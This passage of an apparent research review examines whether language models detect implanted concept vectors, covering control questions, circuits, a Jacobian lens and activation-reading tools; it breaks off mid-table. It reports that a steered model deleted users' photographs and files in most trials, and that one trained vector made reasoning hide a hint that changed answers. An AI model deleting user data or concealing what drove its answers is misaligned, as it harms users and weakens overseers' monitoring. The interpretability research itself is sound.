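Lederman and Mahowald therefore wrote control questions that were closer to the real one. Each prompt still described an intervention on half of the trials, but the question was, for example, whether the model could feel that it had hands, or whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. With strong implants at layer 30, Qwen claimed to feel hands in 29% of trials and answered "yes" about the cow in 16.3%. Without an implant, it always answered the cow question correctly. Qwen reported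 injected thoughts more often than it agreed with either of these claims, so it may have detected some of the implants, but a sizable share of its reports probably reflects a willingness to agree with strange claims.

Lederman and Mahowald also showed Qwen a conversation between a researcher and another model, and asked whether the other model had received an implant. Qwen had no evidence about this. When they put an implant into Qwen, at many layers it answered "yes" about the other model as often as it did about itself. When they put the implant at early layers, it answered "yes" much more often about itself, and in the first version of their paper they took this gap as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. They later lost confidence in that reading. The prompt about the other model was much longer, and when they made the prompt about Qwen equally long, Qwen rarely reported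 implants at early layers in itself either. With a short prompt about another model, part of the gap returned, but they now consider the result too sensitive to wording to settle whether Qwen has such access.

### A loss of confidence in every answer

An implant could also produce extra "yes" answers by raising the entropy, or uncertainty, of all the model's answers. If L moves toward zero on every question, the model's "no" answers become less confident, which looks like a shift toward "yes". Agastya Sridharan tested this idea in the blog post *Introspection or entropy?* by adding questions that the model normally answers with "yes". The table shows which way each explanation predicts an implant will move the answer.

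| Question | Usual answer | Push toward "yes" | Loss of confidence | Real detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did you detect an injected thought? | No | Toward yes | Toward yes | Toward yes |
| Is the Earth flat? | No | Toward yes | Toward yes | No change |
| Was this a control trial? | Yes | Toward yes | Toward no | Toward no |
| Is the Earth round? | Yes | Toward yes | Toward no | No change |

Sridharan ran the questions on 14 open models, with 50 concepts at seven layers and five strengths. Among questions that models usually answer with "no", implants shifted the answers to the detection question and the factual questions by almost the same amount on average, with a difference of 0.013 logits (95% interval from −0.14 to 0.16). But the difference varied by model, from 4.14 logits in a small Qwen model to −2.83 in a larger one.

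The reversed questions gave mixed results. In Qwen-235B, implants moved answers to both kinds of question toward "no", as a loss of confidence would. In Gemma-1B, they moved both toward "yes". In Qwen-14B, an implant made the model more likely to call the trial a control, the opposite of what we would expect if the model detected the implant. Sridharan found a more regular pattern when comparing questions rather than models. The further L started from zero, in either direction, the more an implant moved it back toward zero. Sridharan acknowledges that this measures only the gap between "yes" and "no", and that a better test would measure uncertainty over all possible next tokens.

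In the comments, a member of Pearson-Vogel's team objected that Sridharan had kept steering the models while they answered, which adds noise unrelated to the concept. The team's own experiment stopped the injection before asking the question. Its results are also hard to explain by a general loss of confidence, because random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. However, the team's implants did change the model's answers to some unrelated questions that it often gets wrong. A loss of confidence probably explains many of the reports in experiments that keep steering during the answer, and fewer in experiments that stop beforehand.

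### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

A model might detect an implant without having access to its content. Sridharan tested this by asking models about a concept, such as oceans, while injecting either that concept or a very different one, such as masquerades. None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to answer "yes" when the concepts matched.

Lederman and Mahowald looked instead at which concepts the models named. They injected 821 concepts in about 88,000 trials and counted only coherent replies. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an implant in 53.9% of trials and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of trials at any layer. Neither model reported an implant in the trials without one, but there were only 30 of these trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

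"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. "Apple" seems to be Qwen's default word, since Qwen gives it a 97% probability when asked to name a word. Llama gives it only 0.01%, so its frequent "apple" guesses remain unexplained.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that if the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses should be related to the implanted concept. But their grading makes this hard to test, because they instructed the grading model to accept any answer in the same "semantic neighborhood" and to mark an answer wrong only if it was clearly unrelated. A near miss, such as "hamburger" for "food", therefore counted as correct. The dominance of "apple" still suggests that models often have no idea what the concept is, but the wrong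 guesses are unrelated partly because of how answers were graded.

They also tried to separate noticing from naming in three further experiments:

- They replaced the model's scripted "Ok." with the concept word, such as "Bread." At layer 35, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the rate of detection rose by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer. Without an implant, the models still reported nothing.
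- They stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but with implants at layers 50 to 90 it mentioned the concept much less often.
- They recorded when each guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct ones came after about 15 words for implants at layer 20 and 43 words for implants at layer 35.

The timing result fits the idea that the model detects something, tends toward a default guess, and names the right concept only if continued steering overcomes that default. The other two results support this idea less strongly. Putting "Bread." into the conversation reveals the concept's name but not whether it was implanted, so it could help the model more with naming than with detection. For injections at layers 20 to 40, stopping the injection made no significant difference to mentions of the concept, so steering during the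 reply can't be the main source of the right word there. Those layers include the ones where Qwen's reports about itself most exceeded its reports about another model.

The main evidence that some of an implant's content reaches the model's report comes from an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. The model's choice from a list still depended on the implanted concept after the injection had stopped. Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of an implant can persist without the model recognizing them as its own thought, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also leave this possibility open.

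### Mistaking odd text for an implant

A model may detect that something is unusual without detecting that its activations were edited. In Lindsey's experiment, the model is in an unusual state on exactly the trials with an implant, so detecting either one would lead to the same answers. To separate the two, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which only the text was odd. In this "gaslight" condition, they put instructions before the question telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept, such as sushi, and had to mention it in every response.

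In the two-way test, models could answer only that they had or had not received an injected thought. Gemma-3-27B never reported one on normal trials, but it reported one more often with the obsessive text (48.5% of trials) than with an implant (10.9%). Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which detected implants well, also mistook the text for an implant.

This test was somewhat unfair, because a model that noticed the odd text had no way to report it. In the three-way test, Singh and colleagues also let the model answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B with a prompt written as a conversation.

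| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added obsessive text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model clearly reacted to implants, but it was almost as likely to attribute them to the prompt as to report an injected thought. It could somewhat distinguish implants from odd text in the prompt. When it reported some kind of intervention, it called it an injected thought 52% of the time after an implant and 38% of the time after odd text. With a different wording, it chose the injected-thought option too often in every condition. None of the models that passed the two-way test passed the three-way test reliably.

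The last row of the table suggests a weakness in the test. In 55% of those trials, the model said that nothing had happened, even though the obsessive instructions were in plain view. It could have noticed the 18 lines about sushi without introspection, so it may not have understood what counted as manipulating the prompt. Singh and colleagues also got their best detection rates by injecting in the first few layers, whereas Lindsey's best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Their result shows that detecting implants in the two-way test isn't good evidence that a model recognizes edits in particular. They couldn't test Lindsey's models, so their result doesn't show that Claude would make the same mistakes.

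### Implanted pain that models do not report

A model may also report nothing when an implant strongly affects it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) studied a vector that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had derived by contrasting sentences about pain with sentences about fear, sadness and other states. The experiments used three models, with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Some versions had extra training to stop them from denying that they have feelings.

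Ferrara injected the vector while a model read and answered a neutral task, then asked in a new turn whether anything had changed. The model could choose pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, or nothing. The design builds on *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), an earlier study by Ferrara in which eight open models failed to report implants above chance. It includes three controls:

- Some runs had no implant.
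- Some used random vectors, scaled to change the model's next-token probabilities as much as the pain vector did.
- In a text-only condition, the model reread its own altered answer without any injection, to measure how much the words alone gave away.

The most important comparison is with the text-only condition. With the injection reapplied to the earlier conversation, the two smaller models identified an emotion they had missed from the text alone in only two trials in total, across 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and strength with 120 trials each. The 32-billion-parameter model never named the implanted pain in 2,880 trials.

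The untrained models' failure to report the implant doesn't mean that it had faded before the question. A probe on the activation just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% when only the altered text was available. When Ferrara trained the models to report the implant, they named the right condition in nearly every trial on new tasks.

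The pain vector also changed the models' behavior. Ferrara offered the 32-billion-parameter model one button that would delete a user's photographs and another that would turn on a desk lamp. The model deleted the photographs in 80.2% of trials with the pain vector, 29.2% with a sadness vector, 22.5% with a random vector, and never without an implant. The effect is less specific to pain than these results suggest, because sadness led to as many deletions as pain when the alternative was a switch that did nothing. In a related task, the pain vector often made the model delete a user's files, but the model named pain in none of the 1,212 reports collected under that vector.

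Asking while the injection was still active made little difference at the strength Tagliabue and colleagues used. The models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself. But when Ferrara asked the same steered model to judge the emotional tone of a neutral passage by someone else, it named pain in 38.3% of cases. The vector was affecting whatever the model wrote about, so the 37.8% is no evidence that the model had noticed its own state. Sadness and fear sometimes appeared more often in reports about the model itself than in judgments of the passage, so the lack of reports specific to the model's own state was not equally complete for every emotion.

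"Pain" may not be the best label for this vector. When Llama completed sentences ending in "I feel:", the vector made it use words such as "guilty" and "worthless", and none of the 160 completions contained words for physical pain. If a model had detected something like guilt, the main experiment would have given it no suitable option for reporting it. But a poor label can't explain why the 32-billion-parameter model, without the extra training about feelings, reported no change all 17,640 times.

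### Information a model has and information it reports

The pain study found information that models didn't report. Rubin and colleagues saw the same kind of gap early in OLMo 3's training, but for implants at the first layer, the gap had mostly closed by the end of pretraining. Locating an implant therefore doesn't require the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Since a probe can locate implants even in an untrained network, the localization results of Hahami and colleagues are weak evidence of a general ability to inspect internal computation.

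The gap between a probe's accuracy and the accuracy of a model's answers may also partly reflect training, since Rubin and colleagues trained each probe on 288 labeled trials but gave the model no examples. In Ferrara's study, training the models to report closed the gap, but it may have created a new ability rather than revealed an existing one. When Ferrara trained Qwen2.5-7B on six vectors and tested it on five others, the model named the new ones correctly in at most 6% of trials and called sadness "pain" every time. It had apparently learned to recognize particular vectors rather than to report its states in general.

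### Does detecting an anomaly count as introspection?

Lederman and Mahowald think a model that notices an unusual internal state has learned something about itself, even if it then wrongly guesses "apple". They compare this to an influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often make up explanations for their own behavior. On Lederman and Mahowald's reading, a person can notice that something is going on and still invent what it is. Wrong guesses about the content would then be compatible with introspection, in both people and models.

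Lindsey's argument that a "bread" vector gives a model no obvious reason to say "yes" also supports this view. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a version of this argument, which holds that detection is the strongest existing test against causal bypassing. In causal bypassing, an implant produces a correct report without self-knowledge as an intermediate step. The argument holds only if researchers have ruled out that the implant makes the model more likely to say "yes" in general or less confident.

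Singh and colleagues set a higher standard for introspection by requiring second-order computation, in which a model represents something about its own representations, such as that one of them is abnormal. They agree that a report of an implant depends on something beyond the input text, which they call privileged access. But this dependence can't be enough, because every layer of a model operates on activations. Even classifying the sentiment of a review, which no one calls introspection, relies on them.

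A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain length. It could detect implants reliably, but it would be no more introspective than a thermostat. If a model detects implants the same way, calling this self-monitoring adds nothing to the explanation. The model's answers alone can't show which mechanism it uses, because a simple detector and a real monitor could give identical answers.

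Singh and colleagues concede that their own three-way test also leaves open whether a model monitors its own thoughts. The test shows only whether the model's reports track edits specifically. A model could monitor its thoughts without knowing where they came from, just as a person can notice a tune in their head without knowing what prompted it. A model could also pass the test by learning what edited activations typically look like.

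The two sides therefore disagree more about the definition than about the experiments. Lederman and Mahowald ask whether a report depends on the model's internal state in the right way, while Singh and colleagues also ask what kind of process produces it. The stricter definition seems more useful when researchers want to rely on a model's account of its reasoning, because detecting an abnormality requires much less than describing a thought. An anomaly detector would also not be expected to respond to a natural state, so even perfect detection of implants would be little evidence that a model can report an ordinary thought about bread.

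### What a convincing test would need

The control questions should resemble the detection question in length and format, and the model should be about as sure of its answers to them as it is of its answer to the detection question. Some should have "yes" as the correct answer, because on those questions a loss of confidence would make "yes" less likely, while a push toward "yes" would make it more likely. Researchers should compare changes in logits as well as the answers.

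The injection should end before the question begins. If it has to continue, the same steered model should also answer questions about another model or someone else's text, as in the experiments by Ferrara and by Lederman and Mahowald. The model's reports about itself would then count as evidence only if they exceed those answers.

Random vectors should disrupt the model as much as the concept vectors do, and giving them equal length doesn't ensure this. Ferrara's random vectors had to be between 0.94 and 1.31 times as long as the pain vector to have the same effect on the next-token probabilities. The test should also include odd text as a separate condition, after researchers check that the model can recognize such text when asked about it directly. Graders should record exact matches, near misses and unrelated guesses separately to find out whether the model has access to the concept.

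Singh and colleagues suggest separating the implant from any simple cue that might reveal it. If a model seems to respond to unusually long activations, researchers could lengthen activations without adding a concept, and add a concept without changing their length. The evidence of monitoring would be stronger if the model also used the signal for something besides the report, such as expressing less confidence in its other answers.

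A negative result also needs controls. A probe can confirm that information about the implant reaches the point where the model answers, and a version of the model trained to report implants can confirm that the answer format works. Ferrara's study has both, along with most of the other controls, but no odd-text condition. Its largest model has 32 billion parameters, while the strongest reports of implants without special training come from much larger models.

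## Which parts of the model turn an implant into a report

Several groups have traced implants through a model's later layers to find out what produces its reports. They did this mostly by patching single components between runs with and without an implant.

### Noticing a concept and naming it

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives the most detailed account of a single model, Gemma3-27B. Macar and colleagues implanted 500 concepts, 100 times each, and measured detection and forced identification separately. They counted a detection when the model coherently claimed to notice an injected thought, whatever concept it then named. To test forced identification, they began the reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and checked whether the model continued with the implanted concept.

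The model detected 38.2% of implants on average, but the rate varied widely by concept. It detected 55 concepts, including garlic, at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others, including karma, silk and mirrors. It gave no false positives, but only when prompts were numbered "Trial 1" to "Trial 10". A prompt that began with "Trial 30" reliably made the model claim to detect apples.

Detection was highest for implants in the middle layers, while forced identification kept improving as implants moved toward the last layers. The model therefore seems to need more layers after the implant to answer "yes" than to name the concept.

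Macar and colleagues also tested whether some concept vectors simply point in a "yes" direction. They took the difference between two concept vectors, A − B, and its reverse, B − A. If a single direction decided the answer, at most one of the two could trigger a report. Both triggered reports for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts and 3.2% of pairs of concepts the model usually missed, so a single "yes" direction can't be the whole explanation.

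### Features that support the default "no"

To find the layer responsible, Macar and colleagues replaced each later component's output with its average from runs without an implant. Replacing the output of layer 45's feed-forward network reduced detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%. It was also the only component whose output clearly raised detection when they copied it into a run without an implant. No single attention head or attention layer was critical.

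They then used transcoders to divide the feed-forward networks' outputs into features. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates a feed-forward network but builds its output from a few active features at a time. Many of these features respond to a recognizable kind of text.

Gate features make the model more likely to answer "no". The most important one, in layer 45, responds in ordinary text to the words just before an emphatic "no". It is most active when there is no implant, and both a concept vector and its reverse reduce its activity. When Macar and colleagues restored fewer than 200 gate features to their no-implant values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the reduced values into runs without an implant, the model reported an implant in up to 25.1% of trials.

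Evidence carriers are the features that suppress the gates. They are most common in the layers just after the implant, and their activity rises with injection strength. Some respond to particular concepts, such as a geology feature that responds to a "granite" implant, and others respond to interjections and similar turns of phrase. Hundreds of thousands of carriers each have a tiny effect. Restoring all the carriers that feed the main gate roughly doubled that gate's activity, and restoring 441,000 carriers lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%.

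In this account, an implant activates many evidence carriers, which together suppress the gates that support the default "no". Macar and colleagues chose as gates the features that pushed hardest toward "no", so restoring them was bound to make "no" more likely. Two other findings are more informative. Implants suppress these features, and the 200 features that pushed hardest toward "yes" had no measurable effect on detection.

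The account doesn't rule out a general shift toward "yes" like the one Hahami and colleagues found in a smaller model. An implant that weakens a feature supporting "no" in all kinds of text could also make the model less likely to answer "no" to unrelated questions. The main gate's activity is also only weakly correlated (−0.228) with which concepts the model detects.

Restoring the gates reduced forced identification only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so the model often still had the concept available when it would have denied the implant.

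### What post-training adds

The base version of Gemma3-27B reported an implant in 42.3% of trials without one, and about as often in trials with one. Restoring or copying single components made no meaningful difference in the base version, and its main gate responded much less to implants than the chat version's did. Macar and colleagues measured the gate with a transcoder trained on the chat version, which may exaggerate this difference, but the tests on whole components don't depend on a transcoder.

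To find out which stage of training matters, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage. The model could not tell implants from clean trials after it had learned to imitate example replies, but it could after the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Macar and colleagues then trained the pre-DPO checkpoint in several ways on 5,000 such pairs. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, so a negative number means that the model reported implants more often on clean trials than on trials with an implant.

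| Further training | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected replies shuffled | +0.6 |
| Imitating the preferred replies only | −13.5 |

The comparison between better and worse replies therefore seems to matter, rather than exposure to good ones. No single subject in the training pairs was necessary. Macar and colleagues did not find out how this training produces the gates.

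Other parts of post-training suppress reports. Removing the direction that makes Gemma refuse harmful requests raised detection at strength 2 from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false positives from 0% to 7.3%. Constantly adding a single trained vector to the model's activations raised detection on new concepts by 74.7 percentage points without any false positives.

The trained vector did not make the model generally better at reporting on itself. It hardly changed the model's ability to spot hallucinations, and it substantially reduced how often the model's written reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer.

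### Ten positions with identical text

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the model a prompt that lists ten numbered words, for example from "TOKEN 0: assess" to "TOKEN 9: grading". They add a concept vector to the activation of one word, or change nothing, and the model must answer with the word's number or "none". This format avoids free-form replies, which another language model has to judge. They also avoid transcoders, which only approximate the model's own computation.

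The text is the same in every case. Zou and colleagues compare the model's scores for the eleven allowed answers at the first output position, before it has written anything that could reveal the implant. They also replace the digits with letters or number words and shuffle the labels, which gives six versions of the task. The table shows the averages. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%.

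| Model | Right position, with an implant | "None", without an implant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

These scores overstate how well the models would do on an arbitrary concept, because Zou and colleagues first screened each model's English vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that the model located best. Averaging also obscures failures, such as Llama answering "none" on only 13.3% of prompts without an implant when the digits were shuffled. Each implant was three to six times as long as the activation and was placed in one of the first four layers.

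Two controls address simpler explanations. When Zou and colleagues implanted random vectors of the same length, Qwen named the right position in 0.8% of trials, Llama in 6.7% and Gemma in none, and the models named a position no more often than they did without an implant. When the researchers instead replaced one of the ten words with the concept word and implanted nothing, the models named its position in 1.0% to 10.7% of trials.

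Zou and colleagues take the first control as evidence against a detector that responds to any large disturbance. But the comparison with random vectors favors the concept vectors, because they selected only the concept vectors for success. The second control shows that an odd word doesn't trigger a report by itself. But "none" is the right answer in that case, so a model could have detected the word and still correctly answered "none".

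### Gate heads and router heads

To find the components responsible, Zou and colleagues patched the outputs of attention heads at the last token of the prompt. They first searched the middle layers for 32 heads that together control whether the model names any position at all, and called them gate heads. They ran the search separately for two kinds of patch:

- In a gate-off patch, they start from a run with an implant and give the gate heads their outputs from the matching run without one. "None" answers rose from 37.7% to 81.5% in Qwen, from 25.3% to 60.7% in Llama and from 23.8% to 80.7% in Gemma.
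- In a gate-on patch, they start from a run without an implant and give the gate heads their outputs from a run with one. The models then named a position in 41.8%, 69.3% and 62.6% of trials, up from 10.6%, 37.2% and 12.2%.

Zou and colleagues next patched each head individually and looked for drops in the number of correct positions. In each model, one or two heads in a slightly later layer stood out. These router heads attend to the token just after the altered word. When they were forced to attend to a different position in the list, Qwen named the new position in 63.2% of trials and the true one in 1.6%. The effect was weaker in Gemma, which named the new position in 36.0% of trials and the true one in 27.6%.

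They then patched both groups in runs without an implant to test whether the router heads' information is enough to produce a report. The table shows how often each model named a position.

| Gate heads' outputs | Router heads' outputs | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No implant | No implant | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| No implant | Implant | 14.1% | 42.7% | 9.8% |
| Implant | No implant | 36.2% | 67.7% | 42.7% |
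| Implant | Implant | 50.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

The router heads' outputs alone changed little, so the gate heads have more influence on whether the model reports a position. The router heads add to that influence once the gate heads signal an implant.

The last experiment combines gate head outputs from an implant at one position, such as 2, with router head outputs from an implant at another, such as 7. The models named the router heads' position in 38.0% of trials for Qwen, 37.8% for Llama and 40.1% for Gemma, and the gate heads' position in only 2.9%, 3.2% and 4.9%. Most of the other trials ended in "none" or, especially in Llama, an unrelated position. When Llama named any position, it named the router heads' position only about half the time, compared with about three quarters for Qwen.

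Zou and colleagues also asked why models locate some concepts better than others. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and an implant changes the key. The main change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for well-located concepts as for poorly located ones, but it aligned with the query 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. An implant's direction relative to what the gate heads respond to seems to matter more than its size.

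### Where the two accounts meet

In both accounts, the model answers "no" or "none" by default, and an implant has to overcome that default before the model reports anything. In both, different components handle the content of the report, whether a concept or a position, and researchers can suppress the report while the information about the implant is still present.

The components differ, however. Macar and colleagues found their gates in feed-forward networks and found no attention head that mattered by itself, whereas the gates of Zou and colleagues are attention heads. This difference probably comes partly from the tasks. Zou and colleagues alter one earlier word, so attention has to carry the signal to the last token. In the setup that Macar and colleagues adapted from Lindsey, the vector is already present at the last token. The results on direction are also hard to reconcile. Evidence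 carriers respond to implants in many directions, including reversed ones, but random directions produced no extra reports in the ten-position task.

Researchers found both circuits in runs with implants, so the circuits may not handle natural states. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a much simpler kind of report. They trained models to state an internal value, such as the activation of one neuron, then tested them on natural values and on values the researchers had replaced. After ordinary training, the models reported natural values well but often missed replaced ones, which suggests that they were using other signals that usually accompany the value. Including replaced values in the training fixed most of the problem.

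In the models trained this way, natural and replaced values reached the answer through overlapping but distinct sets of attention heads, with more heads carrying the natural values. The heads for replaced values often acted as gates, attending to the relevant token only when it had been altered. These models had special training and reported numbers rather than concepts, but the result is a reason to doubt that a circuit found with implants also produces reports of ordinary thoughts.

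### A lens for what a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of an activation that can influence what the model says, now or later. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, and here it records how a tiny change to an activation at layer j would change the model's final-layer vectors. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts, all positions i and all later positions i′:

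Jⱼ = average of ∂h(i′, last) / ∂h(i, j), with i′ ≥ i

Multiplying an activation by Jⱼ and then applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every word:

scores = softmax( W · norm( Jⱼ h(i, j) ) )

Here norm rescales the vector, W converts it into word scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the special case without Jⱼ and works less well in earlier layers.

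Averaging separates directions that raise a word's score across contexts from directions whose effect depends on the context. Suppose a small change in one direction raises the score of "bread" by 2 in each of three contexts, for an average effect of 2. If a change in another direction raises the score by 6 in a recipe but lowers it by 3 in each of two other texts, its average effect is 0, so the lens doesn't associate that direction with "bread".

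This gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction, called a lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of all sums of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of the model's activations never accounts for more than 10% of their variance.

### Swapping soccer for rugby

In the simplest test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before Claude answered "Soccer". They then removed the activation's component along the "Soccer" vector and added the same amount along the "Rugby" vector, leaving the rest unchanged, and Claude answered "Rugby". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents the swap as evidence that what the lens reads affects the answer rather than just recording it.

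In a version of the injected-thought experiment, researchers added a single lens vector for a concept, such as "lightning", while Claude read the question. Claude named the concept in most trials, and only at the point in the reply where it belonged, so the vector didn't simply make Claude say the word everywhere. Because the reply began with a scripted claim to have detected a thought, the experiment tests whether Claude can name the injected concept more than whether it notices the injection.

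Lens vectors are computed from effects on output, so we would expect them to change reports. Gurnee and colleagues therefore made ordinary concept vectors with Lindsey's recipe and split each into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. They scaled both parts to the same length and repeated the swaps, counting a success when the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. Pure lens vectors succeeded in 88% of trials, the J-space part in 59% and the remainder in 5%. When they also stopped later layers from writing the concept back into the J-space, the remainder's success rate fell to zero.

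The definition still explains some of this gap, because the split leaves the remainder without the directions that most readily lead to words. Experiments on unspoken reasoning steps are better evidence that the J-space does more than prepare speech. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered 8. Replacing the hidden concept "spider" with "ant" changed its answer to 6. Across 90 such questions, swapping the J-space part of the hidden concept changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%.

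Some tasks don't depend on the J-space. After Claude had read a Spanish passage, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then called the language French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence.

### Implants that land where reports do not read

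These results suggest that some implants are missed because most of a standard implant goes into directions with little effect on what the model can say. The remaining part accounts for 6–7% of the variance, which corresponds to about a quarter of the vector's length. If the two parts are at right angles, the low-effect part alone has a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the full concept vector. By this usual measure, implanting only the low-effect part is almost the same as implanting the full vector, but the model would hardly ever name the concept.

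A probe has no such restriction, because it can learn to use any direction. This could be why Ferrara's probes identified an implanted pain vector that the models didn't report. Splitting that vector with the lens would test this directly.

A model may fail to report an implant because the gate is closed or because the implant is outside the J-space. Forced identification, which starts the model's reply with "Yes", helps to tell these apart. If the model then names the concept, the implant was readable and the default "no" blocked the report. If it still can't name the concept, the implant may be outside the J-space. But the lens covers only concepts that match a single token, so a concept missing from it could still be reportable.

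Readability also seems to matter less for noticing an implant than for naming it. Macar and colleagues measured how strongly each concept vector points toward the output direction for its own word, a cruder measure than the lens. This alignment predicted detection only moderately (rank correlation 0.367), and turning vectors the model had missed toward such output directions didn't help it detect them.

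Natural states can also lie outside the J-space, but a question can bring them in. When Gurnee and colleagues had Claude continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, though no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the passage and Claude answered "46". The remainder of an implanted concept vector seldom entered the J-space, even when the question called for it.

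## Implants as answer keys for tools that read internal states

A reader is any tool that turns an activation into words. The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of single words. Many newer readers write whole sentences, usually by putting the activation into a second language model. When researchers test a reader on an implant, they know at least one concept that a good description should mention.

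### Patchscopes and SelfIE

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, need no training. In both, the researcher patches an activation into a prompt designed to make the model describe the activation's meaning. A Patchscopes prompt might list a few names with a short description of each and end with a placeholder word. The researcher replaces the placeholder's activation with the one under study, and the model continues the pattern by describing the new activation. Dumas and colleagues did much the same when they patched an averaged activation into a dictionary-style prompt. With SelfIE, the researcher patches the same activation into several placeholders and asks the model for a summary. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compares a version of Patchscopes with one placeholder to a version of SelfIE with five.

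These methods are fragile, because in normal use a middle-layer activation never appears in a model's early layers. The result also depends heavily on the activation's length. Li, Guo and colleagues (*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, 2026) tested SelfIE on directions from a sparse autoencoder in Llama-3.1-8B. They tried each direction at five lengths, up to 50 times the original, and kept the best description. These descriptions scored 40.1 out of 100 for similarity to existing labels, while a copy of the same model trained to write such descriptions scored 76.2. A lookup that returned the label of the most similar direction in the training data scored 58.5, so the trained model had learned more than a list of labels.

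### Activation oracles

The question-answering oracle of Karvonen and colleagues is a copy of the model under study (the target model) with a small set of extra trained weights. Its prompt gives the layer the activations came from, one placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Karvonen and colleagues insert the activations at the placeholders after the oracle's second layer, rescaling each one to the length of the oracle's own activation there. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that the oracle therefore receives only the direction of each target-model activation. A concept vector and the same vector at four times the length give the oracle exactly the same input.

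Karvonen and colleagues train their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answers questions about the instructions a chat model is following, such as talking like a pirate. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text's properties, such as its language or whether it is true. In the third, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. None of these tasks involves an implant, so an oracle that names one is generalizing beyond its training.

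### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a reader that can learn mostly without labeled answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a description z. The reconstructor receives only z and produces a vector, AR(z), that should match the original activation. The loss is the squared distance between the two, averaged over many activations and descriptions:

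L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The activations are scaled to length 1, so the loss depends on their direction. To report how well an NLA does, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄. The result is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / ( average of ‖h − h̄‖² )

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

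Training has two stages. In the first, the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarizes what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

In the second stage, the verbalizer describes new activations without summaries to copy, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small reconstruction error. A penalty keeps its writing from drifting too far from where it started. The reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions at the same time. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

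The warm start matters because the loss doesn't require readable text. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. The loss doesn't require true statements either, so a description can help the reconstructor and still contain confabulations.

### What the reader receives

Researchers can test a tool that reads internal states on the concept vector alone or on a full activation with the vector added. They can also give the tool a description of an edit and have it predict the model's output. These tests have different answer keys and support different conclusions.

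| Test | The reader's input | Answer key | What a correct answer supports |
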